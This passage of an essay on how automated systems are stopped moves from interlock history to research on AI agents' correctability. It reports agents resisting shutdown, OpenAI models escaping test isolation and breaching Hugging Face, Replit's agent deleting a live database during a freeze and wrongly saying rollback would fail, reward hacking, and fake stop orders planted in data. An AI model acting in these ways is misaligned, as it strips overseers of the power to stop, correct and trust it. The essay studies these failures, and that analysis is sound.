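The five-second halt applied to the futures contract. A second crisis began in individual shares at about the same time, and *Flash Crash report released* shows that other automatic stops contributed to it.

Many firms make money by standing ready to buy and sell shares throughout the day. They had programmed their systems to pause after unusually large price moves so that staff could assess the situation. When prices fell, many of these systems paused at once. Staff then had to work out whether the prices were real, whether their systems could handle the volume, and whether something terrible had happened that they hadn't heard about. Some firms kept trading on worse terms, and a significant number withdrew altogether. Others went back to trading by hand, but could trade only some of their usual shares because volume had risen almost tenfold.

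Pausing was a sensible precaution for each firm, but together the pauses removed many of the buyers while others kept sending sell orders. Some of those orders were filled at placeholder prices, which firms post only because they must always quote a price. A few shares sold for a penny or less, and others for as much as $100,000. Over 98% of the shares traded in those 20 minutes sold within 10% of their earlier price, so the damage was narrow, but it was severe for the people who sold at a penny.

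The exchange's halt worked better largely because it stopped buyers and sellers together, so prices in the contract couldn't move while people reconsidered. When a single firm paused, the rest of the market kept trading. So whether a machine can be stopped safely depends on what the people and machines around it do next.

Cyber defence poses the same difficulty. Switching off faulty security software may keep a computer running but leaves it exposed to attack. Cutting the computer off protects the rest of the network but may stop essential work. Another automated system can also undo a protective measure. Microsoft warns that a customer's program that regularly re-enables employees' accounts could reactivate one that its Defender security software suspended during an attack.

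Disconnecting Knight's router would have left the firm with large unwanted positions, but they would have stopped growing. Knight's engineers had to weigh this during the crisis. The SEC said the engineers needed clear guidance in advance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

Developers of AI agents face a similar choice. Stopping a coding agent before it deletes a folder leaves the project unchanged, but stopping it halfway through moving a live database could leave customers unable to use the database. Even an agent that immediately accepts the order to stop might need a few more steps to get the database working. Someone has to decide beforehand which steps it may take, because an agent that can always ask for more time is harder to stop.

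## What happened to earlier safety interlocks that slowed work?

Knight Capital had never installed the controls that would have stopped its router, but people in other industries have removed controls that worked. Many of these were interlocks, which are devices or rules that prevent a machine from operating while a safety condition is unmet. An interlock interrupts work much as a permission prompt does, so the history of interlocks gives some idea of who removes such safeguards and why.

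### The seat-belt interlock

From August 1973, American rules required new cars to have an interlock that kept the engine from starting until the people in the front seats had fastened their belts. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) explains that the road safety regulator, NHTSA, wanted it as a stopgap until air bags and other automatic restraints were ready. Earlier cars had only a warning light and buzzer, which drivers could silence by leaving the belt buckled behind them or tying a knot in it. The interlock prevented both tricks by checking that the belt was fastened after someone sat down.

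The seat belt interlock raised belt use at first. Observers at 138 sites found 59% of drivers wearing a belt in 1974 cars, compared with 28% in 1973 cars with the buzzer. But about four in ten drivers had still got round the interlock or unfastened the belt after starting, and belt use fell as more people disconnected the system. In some cars they only had to unplug a connector, according to The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*. A bag of groceries could also register as an unbelted passenger and keep the car from starting. Cars had a bypass button for such faults, but it sometimes failed too.

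Fastening a belt takes a few seconds, so lost time can't explain much of the public anger at the interlock. The Transportation Research Board puts more weight on how intrusive the interlock was (drivers couldn't let the engine idle while unbelted) and on how little testing NHTSA had done. In an early rental-car study, a third of the drivers said they would disconnect such a system in their own car.

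In 1974, Congress barred NHTSA from requiring the seat belt interlock and let owners and dealers remove it. NHTSA replaced it with a reminder lasting four to eight seconds, which barely changed belt use. In a test with rental cars, 13.1% of drivers with the reminder wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8% of drivers without one. According to the National Academies, the 1974 law still prevented NHTSA from requiring stronger reminders 30 years later.

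Belt use eventually rose for other reasons, mainly state laws requiring it. By 2002 it was 80% in states where police could stop a driver just for being unbelted, and 69% elsewhere. Both figures are higher than the interlock achieved, but enforcement doesn't account for the whole difference, because belts had improved by then and more people believed in them.

### Machine guards in German factories

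A typical machine guard is a door with a switch that stops the machine when someone opens it. In *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, a 2006 study for Germany's accident insurers, Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues asked 940 people to estimate the share of guards that workers in metalworking firms bypassed. About two-thirds of the respondents were inspectors or company safety specialists. The average estimate was 37%, including both temporary and permanent bypassing.

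Later publications, such as KAN's *Machine safety* (2012), present the 37% as something the study had shown, but nobody counted the guards. The company safety specialists, who probably knew their own factories best, gave a lower estimate, just under a third.

The study is more informative about why people bypass guards, because inspectors also examined 202 machines with bypassed guards. Disabling the guard took about 12 minutes on average, and in three-quarters of cases it required no special tool or key. If a guard slowed the operator by three minutes a day (an invented figure), bypassing it would recover those 12 minutes in four working days and save about 11 hours over a 220-day working year. People could quickly undo 90% of the bypasses, but they left 69% in place during automatic operation.

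About a quarter of operators said bypassing the guard let them work faster or produce more, and a similar share wanted a better view of the work. Of the machines where people had disabled a guard for automatic running or setup, 30–40% offered no safe way to do the job, even slowly.

Firms tolerated bypassed interlocks in nearly 60% of cases, and in 14% operators were expected to bypass them. In 19 cases, the manufacturer's own installation or maintenance staff had shown people how to do it.

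These machines had been involved in 27 accidents and 13 near-accidents, though Apfeld and colleagues caution that the bypass wasn't necessarily the only cause. Operators rated the danger at 2.5 on a six-point scale, while inspectors rated it at 4.2. The operators were risking their own hands, but most didn't expect to get hurt, which complicates the idea that people will accept a safeguard if they bear the loss themselves.

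*Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen*, a follow-up survey by the accident insurers' association DGUV, collected 839 responses between 2020 and 2022. Respondents estimated that workers bypassed guards on 27.2% of machines, including 10% where the bypass was permanent. This isn't directly comparable with the earlier 37%, because it counts machines instead of guards and covers more industries. However, 57% of respondents thought bypassing had become less common over the previous ten years, while 18.5% thought it had become more common.

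### Why practice drifts toward danger

The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen gave an influential explanation of how this happens without anyone deciding to be unsafe. He pictured an organisation's way of working as a point that moves within three boundaries. The organisation loses too much money to continue if the point crosses the first, staff have more work than they can bear if it crosses the second, and accidents happen if it crosses the third.

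Managers cut costs to avoid financial failure, and workers find easier ways to do the job to avoid overload. Both pressures tend to move the organisation toward the accident boundary. According to the caption to Rasmussen's diagram, reproduced in Surfing Complexity's *Transgressing the boundaries* (2021), behaviour under strong pressures will "very likely migrate toward the boundary of acceptable performance".

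People notice the inconvenience of a safeguard every day, but they can't easily see how close they are to an accident. If an operator disables a guard and nothing happens, the shortcut looks safe. After a few months, everyone may be doing the job that way. Training, inspections and managers who object can counter this.

The model fits the German machine guards well but the seat belts less well, because many drivers objected to the interlock from the start and no gradual drift was needed. It doesn't predict how fast an organisation will move or whether the opposing pressure will be stronger. If respondents to the German survey are right that bypassing has declined, the drift can reverse.

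### When the manufacturer removes the interlock

Drivers and machine operators disabled safeguards that someone else had installed, but the manufacturer of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, left safeguards out of the design.

In the models before the Therac-25, a computer made the machine easier to operate, and hardware interlocks guarded against dangerous settings. Hackaday's *Killed by a Machine* (2015) says that hospitals liked the computer because it set up the machine faster than a person could, so they could treat more patients a day. The manufacturer, AECL, removed many of the hardware interlocks from the Therac-25 and, as Computing Cases' *System Safety* explains, relied almost entirely on software for safety. Hospitals already had the faster set-up with the interlocks in place, so removing them probably saved AECL some parts but saved hospitals little time.

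The Therac-25 went into service in 1983 and treated thousands of patients without trouble. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that it then gave massive overdoses to six known patients between June 1985 and January 1987, causing deaths and serious injuries. AECL's remedies included a hardware circuit that detects an unsafe level of radiation and cuts off the beam after one pulse. The circuit works even if the software is wrong, and it shouldn't slow an ordinary treatment. But Leveson, looking back 30 years after the accidents in *The Therac-25*, notes that software often controls the hardware backups that machines still have.

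Uber disabled an automatic safeguard partly because it conflicted with the company's self-driving system. Uber was testing that system in modified Volvo cars, which came with their own collision warning and emergency braking. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the official American accident investigation, explains that Volvo's systems switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

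Uber's software could brake too, but the company worried that false alarms would cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. So when the software detected an emergency, it waited one second before braking, which gave it time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over. It didn't alert the operator during that second. If full braking could still prevent a collision after that, the car braked. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, because Uber hadn't designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

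On 18 March 2018, one of these cars was travelling at about 45 mph in Tempe, Arizona, when a woman began to cross the road with her bicycle. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then waited for one second. The operator, who had been looking down toward her phone, began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph and killed her.

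Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its own emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so the results may be too favourable. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's systems available while its own software was driving, which suggests the incompatibility had been a solvable engineering problem. Uber also changed its software to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when braking couldn't prevent a collision.

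The concern about false alarms was still reasonable, because a car that brakes hard for no reason can cause a crash. Of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode, 25 were rear-end collisions in which another vehicle hit the test car, though the test car may not have braked unnecessarily in any of them. Uber's more serious mistake was to weaken the automatic safeguard and depend on a person who had little to do. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but it called such distraction a typical effect of automation and found that Uber had done too little to prevent it.

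### What makes an interlock last?

| Case | False alarms | How people removed or bypassed it | Who was at risk | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat-belt interlock | Could mistake groceries for passengers | Drivers disconnected it, sometimes by unplugging a connector | Mainly the people in the car | Federal rule for new cars until Congress intervened |
| German machine guards | Not a main complaint | Operators disabled them in about 12 minutes | Operators and others near the machine | Rules against easy bypassing, but many firms tolerated it |
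| Therac-25 | Not known to be a reason | AECL left many out of the design | Patients | AECL made changes after talks with the regulator and users |
| Uber's test cars | Uber's reason for delaying its own braking | Uber designed the delay and the Volvo switch-off | Other road users, as well as the operator | No detailed federal safety rules for such tests and weak state oversight |

False alarms can turn people against an interlock, but the German machine guards show that an accurate one can also get in the way of work. Making an interlock hard to bypass deters drivers and machine operators, but it does little to stop a manufacturer from leaving it out.

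Who bears the harm also matters, but self-interest isn't enough to keep a safeguard in place, since drivers and operators removed devices that protected them. These users could at least say how much they disliked the devices, and Congress listened to them about seat belts. A pedestrian in Tempe had no say in how Uber's car braked. Strangers put at risk by a machine can't refuse to use it if it lacks an interlock, so somebody else has to insist on one.

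The best evidence about enforcement comes from the second German survey. In firms where a manager had known about a bypass, respondents estimated that workers disabled guards on 33% of machines, compared with 22.9% in firms where managers didn't tolerate it. Permanent bypasses were nearly twice as common (10.9% versus 5.7%), and about twice the share of respondents reported an accident caused by one (36.8% versus 17.9%). Firms with tolerant managers may also have had older or more awkward machines, so tolerance may not explain the whole difference.

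Some interlocks do last. On the survey's estimates, workers left the guards alone on nearly three-quarters of machines. Some safety devices have no physical barrier, such as light barriers, which stop the machine when someone reaches into the danger area. Only 14.9% of respondents said people bypassed such devices often or constantly, compared with 45.4% for movable guards such as interlocked doors. DGUV attributes the difference to workers finding the devices without a barrier less disruptive. A light barrier doesn't block the operator's view, and nobody has to open and close it.

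One interlock in Uber's cars was also still in place at the time of the crash. Operators could switch on the self-driving system only on routes the company had already mapped. Uber had little reason to remove this restriction because the software used the maps to locate the car. An interlock is much easier to keep when the machine needs the condition it enforces in order to work.

### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

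The resemblance is strongest for permission prompts. Like a guard door, a prompt interrupts the work every time but rarely prevents an accident, and many users switch prompts off. The German evidence suggests that telling users to be more careful will achieve less than removing their reason to switch prompts off. *Playing Dangerously with Fire* (Hofmann, 2022) attributes most bypassing of guards to designers who didn't fit the protection to the way people operate the machine. The filesystem that holds back an agent's changes for review is somewhat like a light barrier, because it protects the user without stopping the work each time.

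Developers' decisions are more like the Therac-25 case. If a developer trains a model to defer less, or weakens a default setting, the change can reach every customer without any of them bypassing a safeguard. An inspector can often spot a disabled switch on a machine, but Apfeld and colleagues note that finding a change in software takes close analysis. A change in a model's disposition may be even harder to find, because it might appear only in unusual situations.

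The comparison fails in one important way because an AI agent's willingness to stop depends on its training and on how it interprets the situation. When an operator opens a guard door, the switch stops the machine whatever job it is doing. An agent may also bypass a restriction itself, as some coding agents have done when refused access to a file. A factory worker has to choose to spend 12 minutes disabling a guard, but an agent could get round a restriction in seconds while its user is away.

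A safeguard that can interpret a situation can also be less annoying. The seat-belt interlock couldn't distinguish groceries from a passenger, but an AI reviewer might recognise that a folder contains only temporary files and let the agent delete it. Respondents to the second German survey seem to want something similar for machines. When asked what would best prevent bypassing, 72.4% chose intelligent guards, such as cameras that can distinguish people from machinery.

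Unlike a simple switch, a safeguard that uses judgement can judge wrongly or be persuaded that an exception is justified. The circuit that AECL added to the Therac-25 was useful because it didn't depend on the software it was checking. For AI agents, the closest equivalent is a limit that the operating system enforces, such as denying access to a live database. This still works if the agent misunderstands an instruction or resists being stopped, provided the agent can't change the limit.

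## Do training and benchmarks discourage AI agents from checking in?

AI agents may learn in training to keep working rather than check in. Developers train them partly by giving them tasks and rewarding them for finishing. If nobody is there to answer questions during training, an agent has little reason to learn to ask any.

### How automatic grading rewards guessing

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, and the developer adjusts it to make high-scoring behavior more likely. For coding tasks, a program can do the scoring. The agent works alone in a sandbox, and when it finishes, the program tests its code and scores the attempt 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. This setup lets a developer run huge numbers of attempts without paying people to grade them, but it often leaves the agent with nobody to consult.

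Suppose the instructions leave out a detail, such as the format for dates, and the agent's best guess is right with probability p. Guessing scores p on average. If a question counts as a failure, asking scores 0, so the agent should never ask, even when its guess has only a 1% chance of being right.

Now suppose somebody can answer. Asking leads to success with probability r, and the grader deducts k for the question. The agent should ask when

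r − k > p.

With r = 0.95 and k = 0.1, it should ask whenever its guess has less than an 85% chance of being right.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) makes a similar argument about factual questions. If a test gives no more credit for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer, a model scores better by guessing whenever it has a chance of being right. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited benchmarks that grade this way, including SWE-bench, in which agents fix real software bugs. It may do more harm to discourage questions than to discourage "I don't know", because a question can lead to the right answer.

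Pass-or-fail grading also treats all failures alike. An agent that wrecks a database scores 0, and so does one that gets a date format wrong. If the grader deducted a further d for each failure, asking would be worthwhile when

(r − p) × (1 + d) > k,

because asking raises the chance of success by r − p, and each failure avoided is now worth 1 + d. With d = 4, the agent in the example should ask unless its guess has at least a 93% chance of being right.

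### How agents handle incomplete instructions

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents ask when they need to. They put three to five gaps in each of 300 software and database tasks. One task, for example, is to count the "quick pit stops" in a set of racing records, but the agent isn't told how quick a stop must be. They rejected gaps that an agent could fill by searching or guessing. A language model that had the missing details played the human and answered only questions about a gap.

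| Model | Database tasks, full information | Database tasks, gaps and a chance to ask | Software tasks, full information | Software tasks, gaps and a chance to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

These are the shares of tasks that a model solved at least once in three attempts. (The paper's text gives slightly different figures for the best results with gaps, 38% and 12%.)

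An agent can ask most of the necessary questions and still fail most of its tasks, so the low scores don't mean that the agents rarely asked. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in the database tasks. If each task had four gaps and the model had an independent 61% chance of resolving each one, it would resolve all four in only 14% of attempts. It would do so at least once in three attempts on 36% of tasks, which is close to its actual score.

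Reviewing a plan beforehand is useful, but agents still need to ask questions as they work. When Claude could ask questions but couldn't look at the database, the share of gaps it resolved fell from 61% to 11%, because most gaps became apparent only during the work.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on 48 tasks. It ran each of five models in four harnesses (the software that manages an agent's context and tools). Nobody answered the agents' questions, so an agent that stopped to ask usually left its work unfinished. Success averaged 76.5% with full instructions, 12.5% when the goal was missing and 19.4% when necessary context was missing.

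When the instructions left out a constraint, such as which files the agent may not use, success fell to zero. Agents still produced the required result in 77.5% of runs, compared with 77.0% with full instructions, but they almost always broke the missing rule. A grader that checked only the result would have missed these violations, so it would give an agent no reason to ask what it was allowed to do.

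Agents broke a rule in about 53% of runs when the instructions mentioned it ambiguously, which is harder to excuse than breaking a rule nobody mentioned. Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers to the questions agents did ask would have raised success by 24 percentage points when the goal was missing, but by only about three when a constraint was missing or ambiguous.

How often agents ask depends on the harness, the software around the model, as well as on training. The same five models asked in 26.6% of runs with incomplete instructions in one harness, and in 8.5–10.7% in the other three. A company that wants its agents to ask more may therefore be able to change the harness without retraining the model.

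The timing of a question matters too. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving agents a missing detail at set points in their work. In one set of tasks, agents that learned the goal a tenth of the way through succeeded 78% of the time, almost as often as those that knew it from the start (80%). Agents that learned it 70% of the way through succeeded 39% of the time, no more often than those that never learned it (40%). The drop is large, although the samples were small.

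Gulati and colleagues also let three older models ask whenever they liked. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the two that asked raised their first question 43% and 50% of the way through. By then, asking the user about the goal interrupts them for very little benefit.

### Stopping when the evidence says to

Sometimes an agent's own results show that it should stop. In a factory project, for example, an agent should check that a gauge is reliable before it analyses the measurements. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on such decisions. It paired cases in which the agent should continue with similar cases in which it should stop or change course, so an agent couldn't do well by always stopping.

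The models made the right choice in 92% of the cases where they should have continued and 19% of the cases where they should have stopped or changed course. In 174 of the errors, the agent correctly reported the result that ruled out the next analysis, then ran that analysis anyway. This scoring is strict because it counts running the analysis as an error even if the agent later disregards it. Experts who read a sample of the final reports estimated that agents had relied on invalid evidence in 47% of the cases where they should have stopped or changed course (plausible range 31% to 61%).

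Peng and colleagues don't claim to know the cause. Training that rewards completion is one candidate, but the agents may also have assumed the user wanted a full report. To test how much permission helps, the researchers told the agents they could stop. One model's accuracy rose from 23% to 79% on cases where it shouldn't continue, but fell from 82% to 67% on cases where it should. The other 12 models stayed below 50% on cases where they shouldn't continue.

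Each full run had 300 decisions, and continuing was right in 248 of them. The model that improved most therefore went from about 215 right decisions to about 207. A benchmark that only counted right decisions would rank the more careful version lower, even if the mistakes it avoided were much more serious than the ones it added.

### Do agents obey an order to stop?

In the best-known experiment on this, Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model received a warning that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting shutdown if it still answered later problems.

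According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88–95% of runs when nobody had told them to allow it. When the user told them to allow it, GPT-5 never resisted, o3 resisted in 2% of runs and Grok 4 in 72%. Telling Grok 4 that this instruction took priority over all others reduced its resistance rate to 2%.

The models may have resisted because they valued their own survival, or because their other instructions conflicted with the user's request to finish the problems. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that three models stopped resisting entirely when the instructions explained how to comply. Thorstad notes that the models also complied when told that they would be wiped and replaced by a better system. A model that valued its survival should have resisted most in that case, so this favours the explanation that the instructions conflicted.

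However, unclear wording doesn't easily explain all of the resistance. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that most models in Schlatter and colleagues' study became more likely to resist shutdown when the instruction to allow it moved from the user's message to the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that are supposed to outrank the user's.

A third explanation, persistence at the task, fits both findings fairly well. It is also the explanation that the argument from Soares and colleagues would predict, since an agent with no fear of death could still resist shutdown in order to finish its task. Someone trying to stop an agent mainly needs to know whether a clear order reliably outweighs the task. In this experiment it usually did, but Thorstad rightly cautions that the study used a single task in which resisting did no harm.

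*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models in more varied situations. Thornley, who proved the theorem about patient agents, is one of the researchers. The researchers inserted an order to stop at different points in recorded coding sessions and looked at what the model did next. The model could check a digital signature to confirm that the order came from its authorised operator. Across 63,000 tests, models failed to stop in 0.8% of cases on one coding benchmark, 3.6% on another and 1.4% in sessions recorded with real developers.

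The rates were usually much higher without the signature check. The researchers also hid fake orders in files and other data that the agent read while working, and the right response to these was to carry on with the task.

| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no signature check | Stopped for a fake order, no signature check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
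| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

All the figures in the table come from Terminal-Bench 2, the benchmark with the highest overall failure rate. Without a signature, Gemini usually obeyed real orders but also obeyed most of the fake ones, while Fable 5 ignored nearly all the fake orders but also almost a quarter of the real ones. So some of what looks like resistance is reasonable suspicion, and developers can reduce it by giving agents a way to check who sent an order. That seems cheaper than training a model to obey anyone who tells it to stop, which would also let attackers stop it.

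In the real developers' sessions, about 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed the signature, so suspicion doesn't explain every failure. Those cases are less than 1% of all the tests on those sessions, but they matter most for correctability. Some agents gave unfinished work as their reason. Kimi K3, told to stop because it had nearly used up its token budget, wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

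A second model sorted these stated reasons, and they may not be the real causes. Some failures look like confusion over the response format. In 18.5% of the failures the second model sorted from the developers' sessions, the agent agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone. On the two benchmarks, the models only proposed their next step, so the results don't show whether they would have kept going after a second order.

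### Persistence and the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking internal cybersecurity tests got around the controls that isolated them from the internet, then broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were running with reduced safeguards, and an unreleased research model was mainly responsible.

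OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that reward hacking is common, meaning that models often earn high scores in ways their developers didn't intend. It describes persistence as valuable but says it can also amplify misalignment. Some problems were mistakenly impossible to solve, and the models kept looking for a way to succeed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of test environments. OpenAI also found that its training may have inadvertently rewarded unintended methods.

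This could happen because of the grading formula. If a task is impossible, honest work scores 0, and so does reporting that the task is broken. A trick with any chance of fooling the grader scores higher on average than either. A developer who trains on many tasks will probably include some broken ones by accident, and training on those can teach a model that giving up never earns a reward.

These were hacking tests with weakened safeguards, so we can't tell from the breach how often an ordinary coding agent would do something similar. But persistence is hard to remove without making an agent less useful, because a programmer who leaves it to work alone needs it to keep going after the first error message. The difficulty is teaching it which obstacles it may work around.

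### Training agents to check in

Developers can change what training rewards. After the breach, OpenAI said it was training for behaviours including stopping safely when a task is broken or impossible. The best evidence that such training can work comes from experiments that changed the scoring.

Trinh and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion parameters to ask about real gaps without asking too much. Their score combines the share of gaps the agent resolves with the share of its questions that are relevant. An agent that resolves four of five gaps but asks 50 questions, only four of them relevant, scores 14.5%. Training on a version of this score improved the model's questions and its success rate, and the gains carried over between software and database tasks. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a model trained to ask relevant, answerable questions matched GPT-5's success rate while asking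 an average of 3.0 questions per task instead of 5.1.

Rewarding a model for admitting doubt also works. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), a small model that had rarely declined to answer began declining 55.2% of the questions in one factual test, and its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. The training gave as much credit for expressing uncertainty as for a correct answer, so the model could have earned full marks by declining everything, but it didn't. A scoring rule influences what a model learns without fully determining it, which may help explain why current agents ask questions at all, and why Claude Code asks more often on complex tasks than on simple ones.

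Teaching an agent to ask usually requires a simulated user, which answers at once. Real users may be busy or not know the answer, so the developer has to choose a penalty for asking that stands in for their time. If the penalty is too low, the agent will pester people, and if it is too high, the agent will go back to guessing. Getting this right also does little to improve scores on the usual benchmarks. Trinh and colleagues note that an agent that makes a lucky guess scores the same as one that asks to be sure.

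*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that if agents instead learn from real users, and developers treat approvals as a sign of success, tired users who approve everything will teach the agents the wrong lesson. An agent could earn more approvals by writing confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make its users even less likely to notice a mistake. The paper doesn't show that this has happened. It recommends checking approvals against independent measures of how well people are reviewing, such as whether users catch known errors planted in an agent's work.

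## Do buyers pay for AI they can steer and stop?

Teaching an agent to check in takes extra training, which a developer has more reason to pay for if customers value the result. Buyers seem to value AI that follows their instructions, and many use controls that protect their own systems. There is much less evidence that they would pay to let the developer or the public correct a model.

### The case of InstructGPT

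OpenAI trained GPT-3 to continue text, so the model often failed to do what a customer asked. When researchers asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it produced more story prompts. InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to follow instructions, wrote the story.

To train their model, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022) had about 40 contractors write example answers and rank the model's own answers from best to worst. They then trained a second model to predict those rankings and used its predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning.

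The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3, which was the same size, 85% of the time. When GPT-3's prompt included worked examples to help it, they still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter version mentioned earlier to GPT-3, which is over 100 times larger. For the largest model, the reinforcement learning used less than 2% as much computing as GPT-3's original training. (Leike's estimate of 5–20% also counts people's time.)

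The training initially made the model worse at some standard reading and translation tests. Mixing in some of the kind of training GPT-3 originally received removed most of the loss. Ouyang and colleagues cared about this because developers might not adopt a safety method that makes models much less capable, a loss known as an "alignment tax".

This is strong evidence that ignoring the user makes a model a worse product. However, the contractors were paid judges who weren't choosing what to buy, and they agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. Leike's report that most of OpenAI's customers also preferred InstructGPT is closer to evidence of demand.

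### Why the ability to undo mistakes can sell autonomy

Buyers may also hand over more work if they can reverse mistakes. In the earlier example, a good action gained 10 and a bad one lost 50. If a fifth of the agent's actions are bad, letting it act alone loses 2 on average, so a sensible buyer wouldn't allow it. If the buyer can undo most of the damage, so that a bad action loses only 5, the same agent gains 7 on average (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5).

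Without rollback, which restores an earlier version of the customer's work, the agent is worth using alone only if fewer than one action in six is bad. With rollback, the limit rises to two in three. A seller that charges by usage therefore has a good reason to offer rollback, but less reason to offer permission prompts, which slow the agent down and may reduce usage.

### Replit's deleted database

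Replit sells a coding agent that builds and runs apps for people who may not know how to program. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was testing it. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any changes to live systems. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

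The agent then told Lemkin that rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data himself. (OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) describes the loss as permanent, but its summary is AI-generated and seems wrong about this.) Lemkin asked publicly how anyone could use a tool in production "if it ignores all orders and deletes your database".

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and, according to SFist (2025), offered a refund. He announced better rollback and automatic separation of the development database, where the agent works, from the live one. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that Replit described the separation as essential for building trust.

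Masad also promised a mode in which the agent would plan without changing the code, and Replit (2025) released one on 5 September. Two weeks later, Replit let customers choose how independently the agent works. The settings range from Low, in which the agent only carries out a task list, to Max, which offers "completely autonomous planning".

One customer's public complaint seems to have led to real controls within weeks. But they mainly limit the damage a disobedient agent can do, and don't show that the agent became more likely to obey a freeze. Tom's Hardware took Masad's response to mean that a freeze would now hold, but in the part Fortune quotes, he answers the complaint about the freeze by promising the planning mode. The separation may well be the better way to protect Lemkin's data, since it works even if the agent misunderstands an order. It is less useful to someone who needs the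 agent to stop doing something its access allows.

The incident doesn't appear to have done Replit lasting commercial harm. *Replit passes $500M/year* (Asplund, 2026) estimates that the company's annualised revenue grew from $300 million at the end of 2025 to $525 million in April 2026. The new controls may have reassured customers, or customers may have cared more about what the agent could build. Replit's Enterprise plan adds governance features and lets staff sign in through their company's own system, which suggests that Replit expects larger customers to pay for control. But the plan bundles these with other features, so we can't tell from its sales how much the control is worth.

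### What companies keep when they drop the prompts

Buyers' statements about control are weaker evidence than what they build or switch on. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic blog post about three companies that use Claude Code, contains some evidence of both kinds.

Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, hated approving every command, but the company's security and legal staff considered skipping permission checks too dangerous. Before auto mode existed, Nuro engineer Kai Zhou began building a system that sent each action to a small model, which approved the routine 90% and referred sensitive actions to a person. The working time Zhou spent on it is better evidence of demand than a favourable quote.

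All three companies kept some controls after they adopted auto mode:

- At Nuro, engineers block the most dangerous commands outright, and Zhou goes back to manual approval when the agent reviews a colleague's code.
- An engineer at Gusto, a business software company, checks every action by hand when he works on live infrastructure.
- At Garner Health, a manager doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people, and he says it would be very dangerous to let staff build their own workflows without activity records.

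These people want to make the decision themselves when a mistake would be expensive or embarrass them in front of colleagues, and otherwise prefer not to be asked. Users in general behave similarly, since they reject Claude Code's plans far more often than its permission prompts. Vorwerck also reports that Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, so Anthropic is selling fewer interruptions at least as much as control.

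Anthropic chose these customers to promote its product, so they may not be typical. A survey that made buyers choose between products with different controls and prices, or records of contracts won or lost over those controls, would be more informative. Some buyers may also want only the appearance of control. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes a "checkbox problem", in which human oversight means completing compliance paperwork without any real power over the system.

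### Do insurers reward control?

Insurers could reward correctability by charging less to firms that can stop their agents. PYMNTS's *Is the Enterprise Insurance Market Agentic AI's Hidden Ceiling?* predicts that cover and premiums may come to depend on permission controls, human approval and audit trails. So far, some of the most prominent policy changes exclude AI whether or not it has these safeguards.

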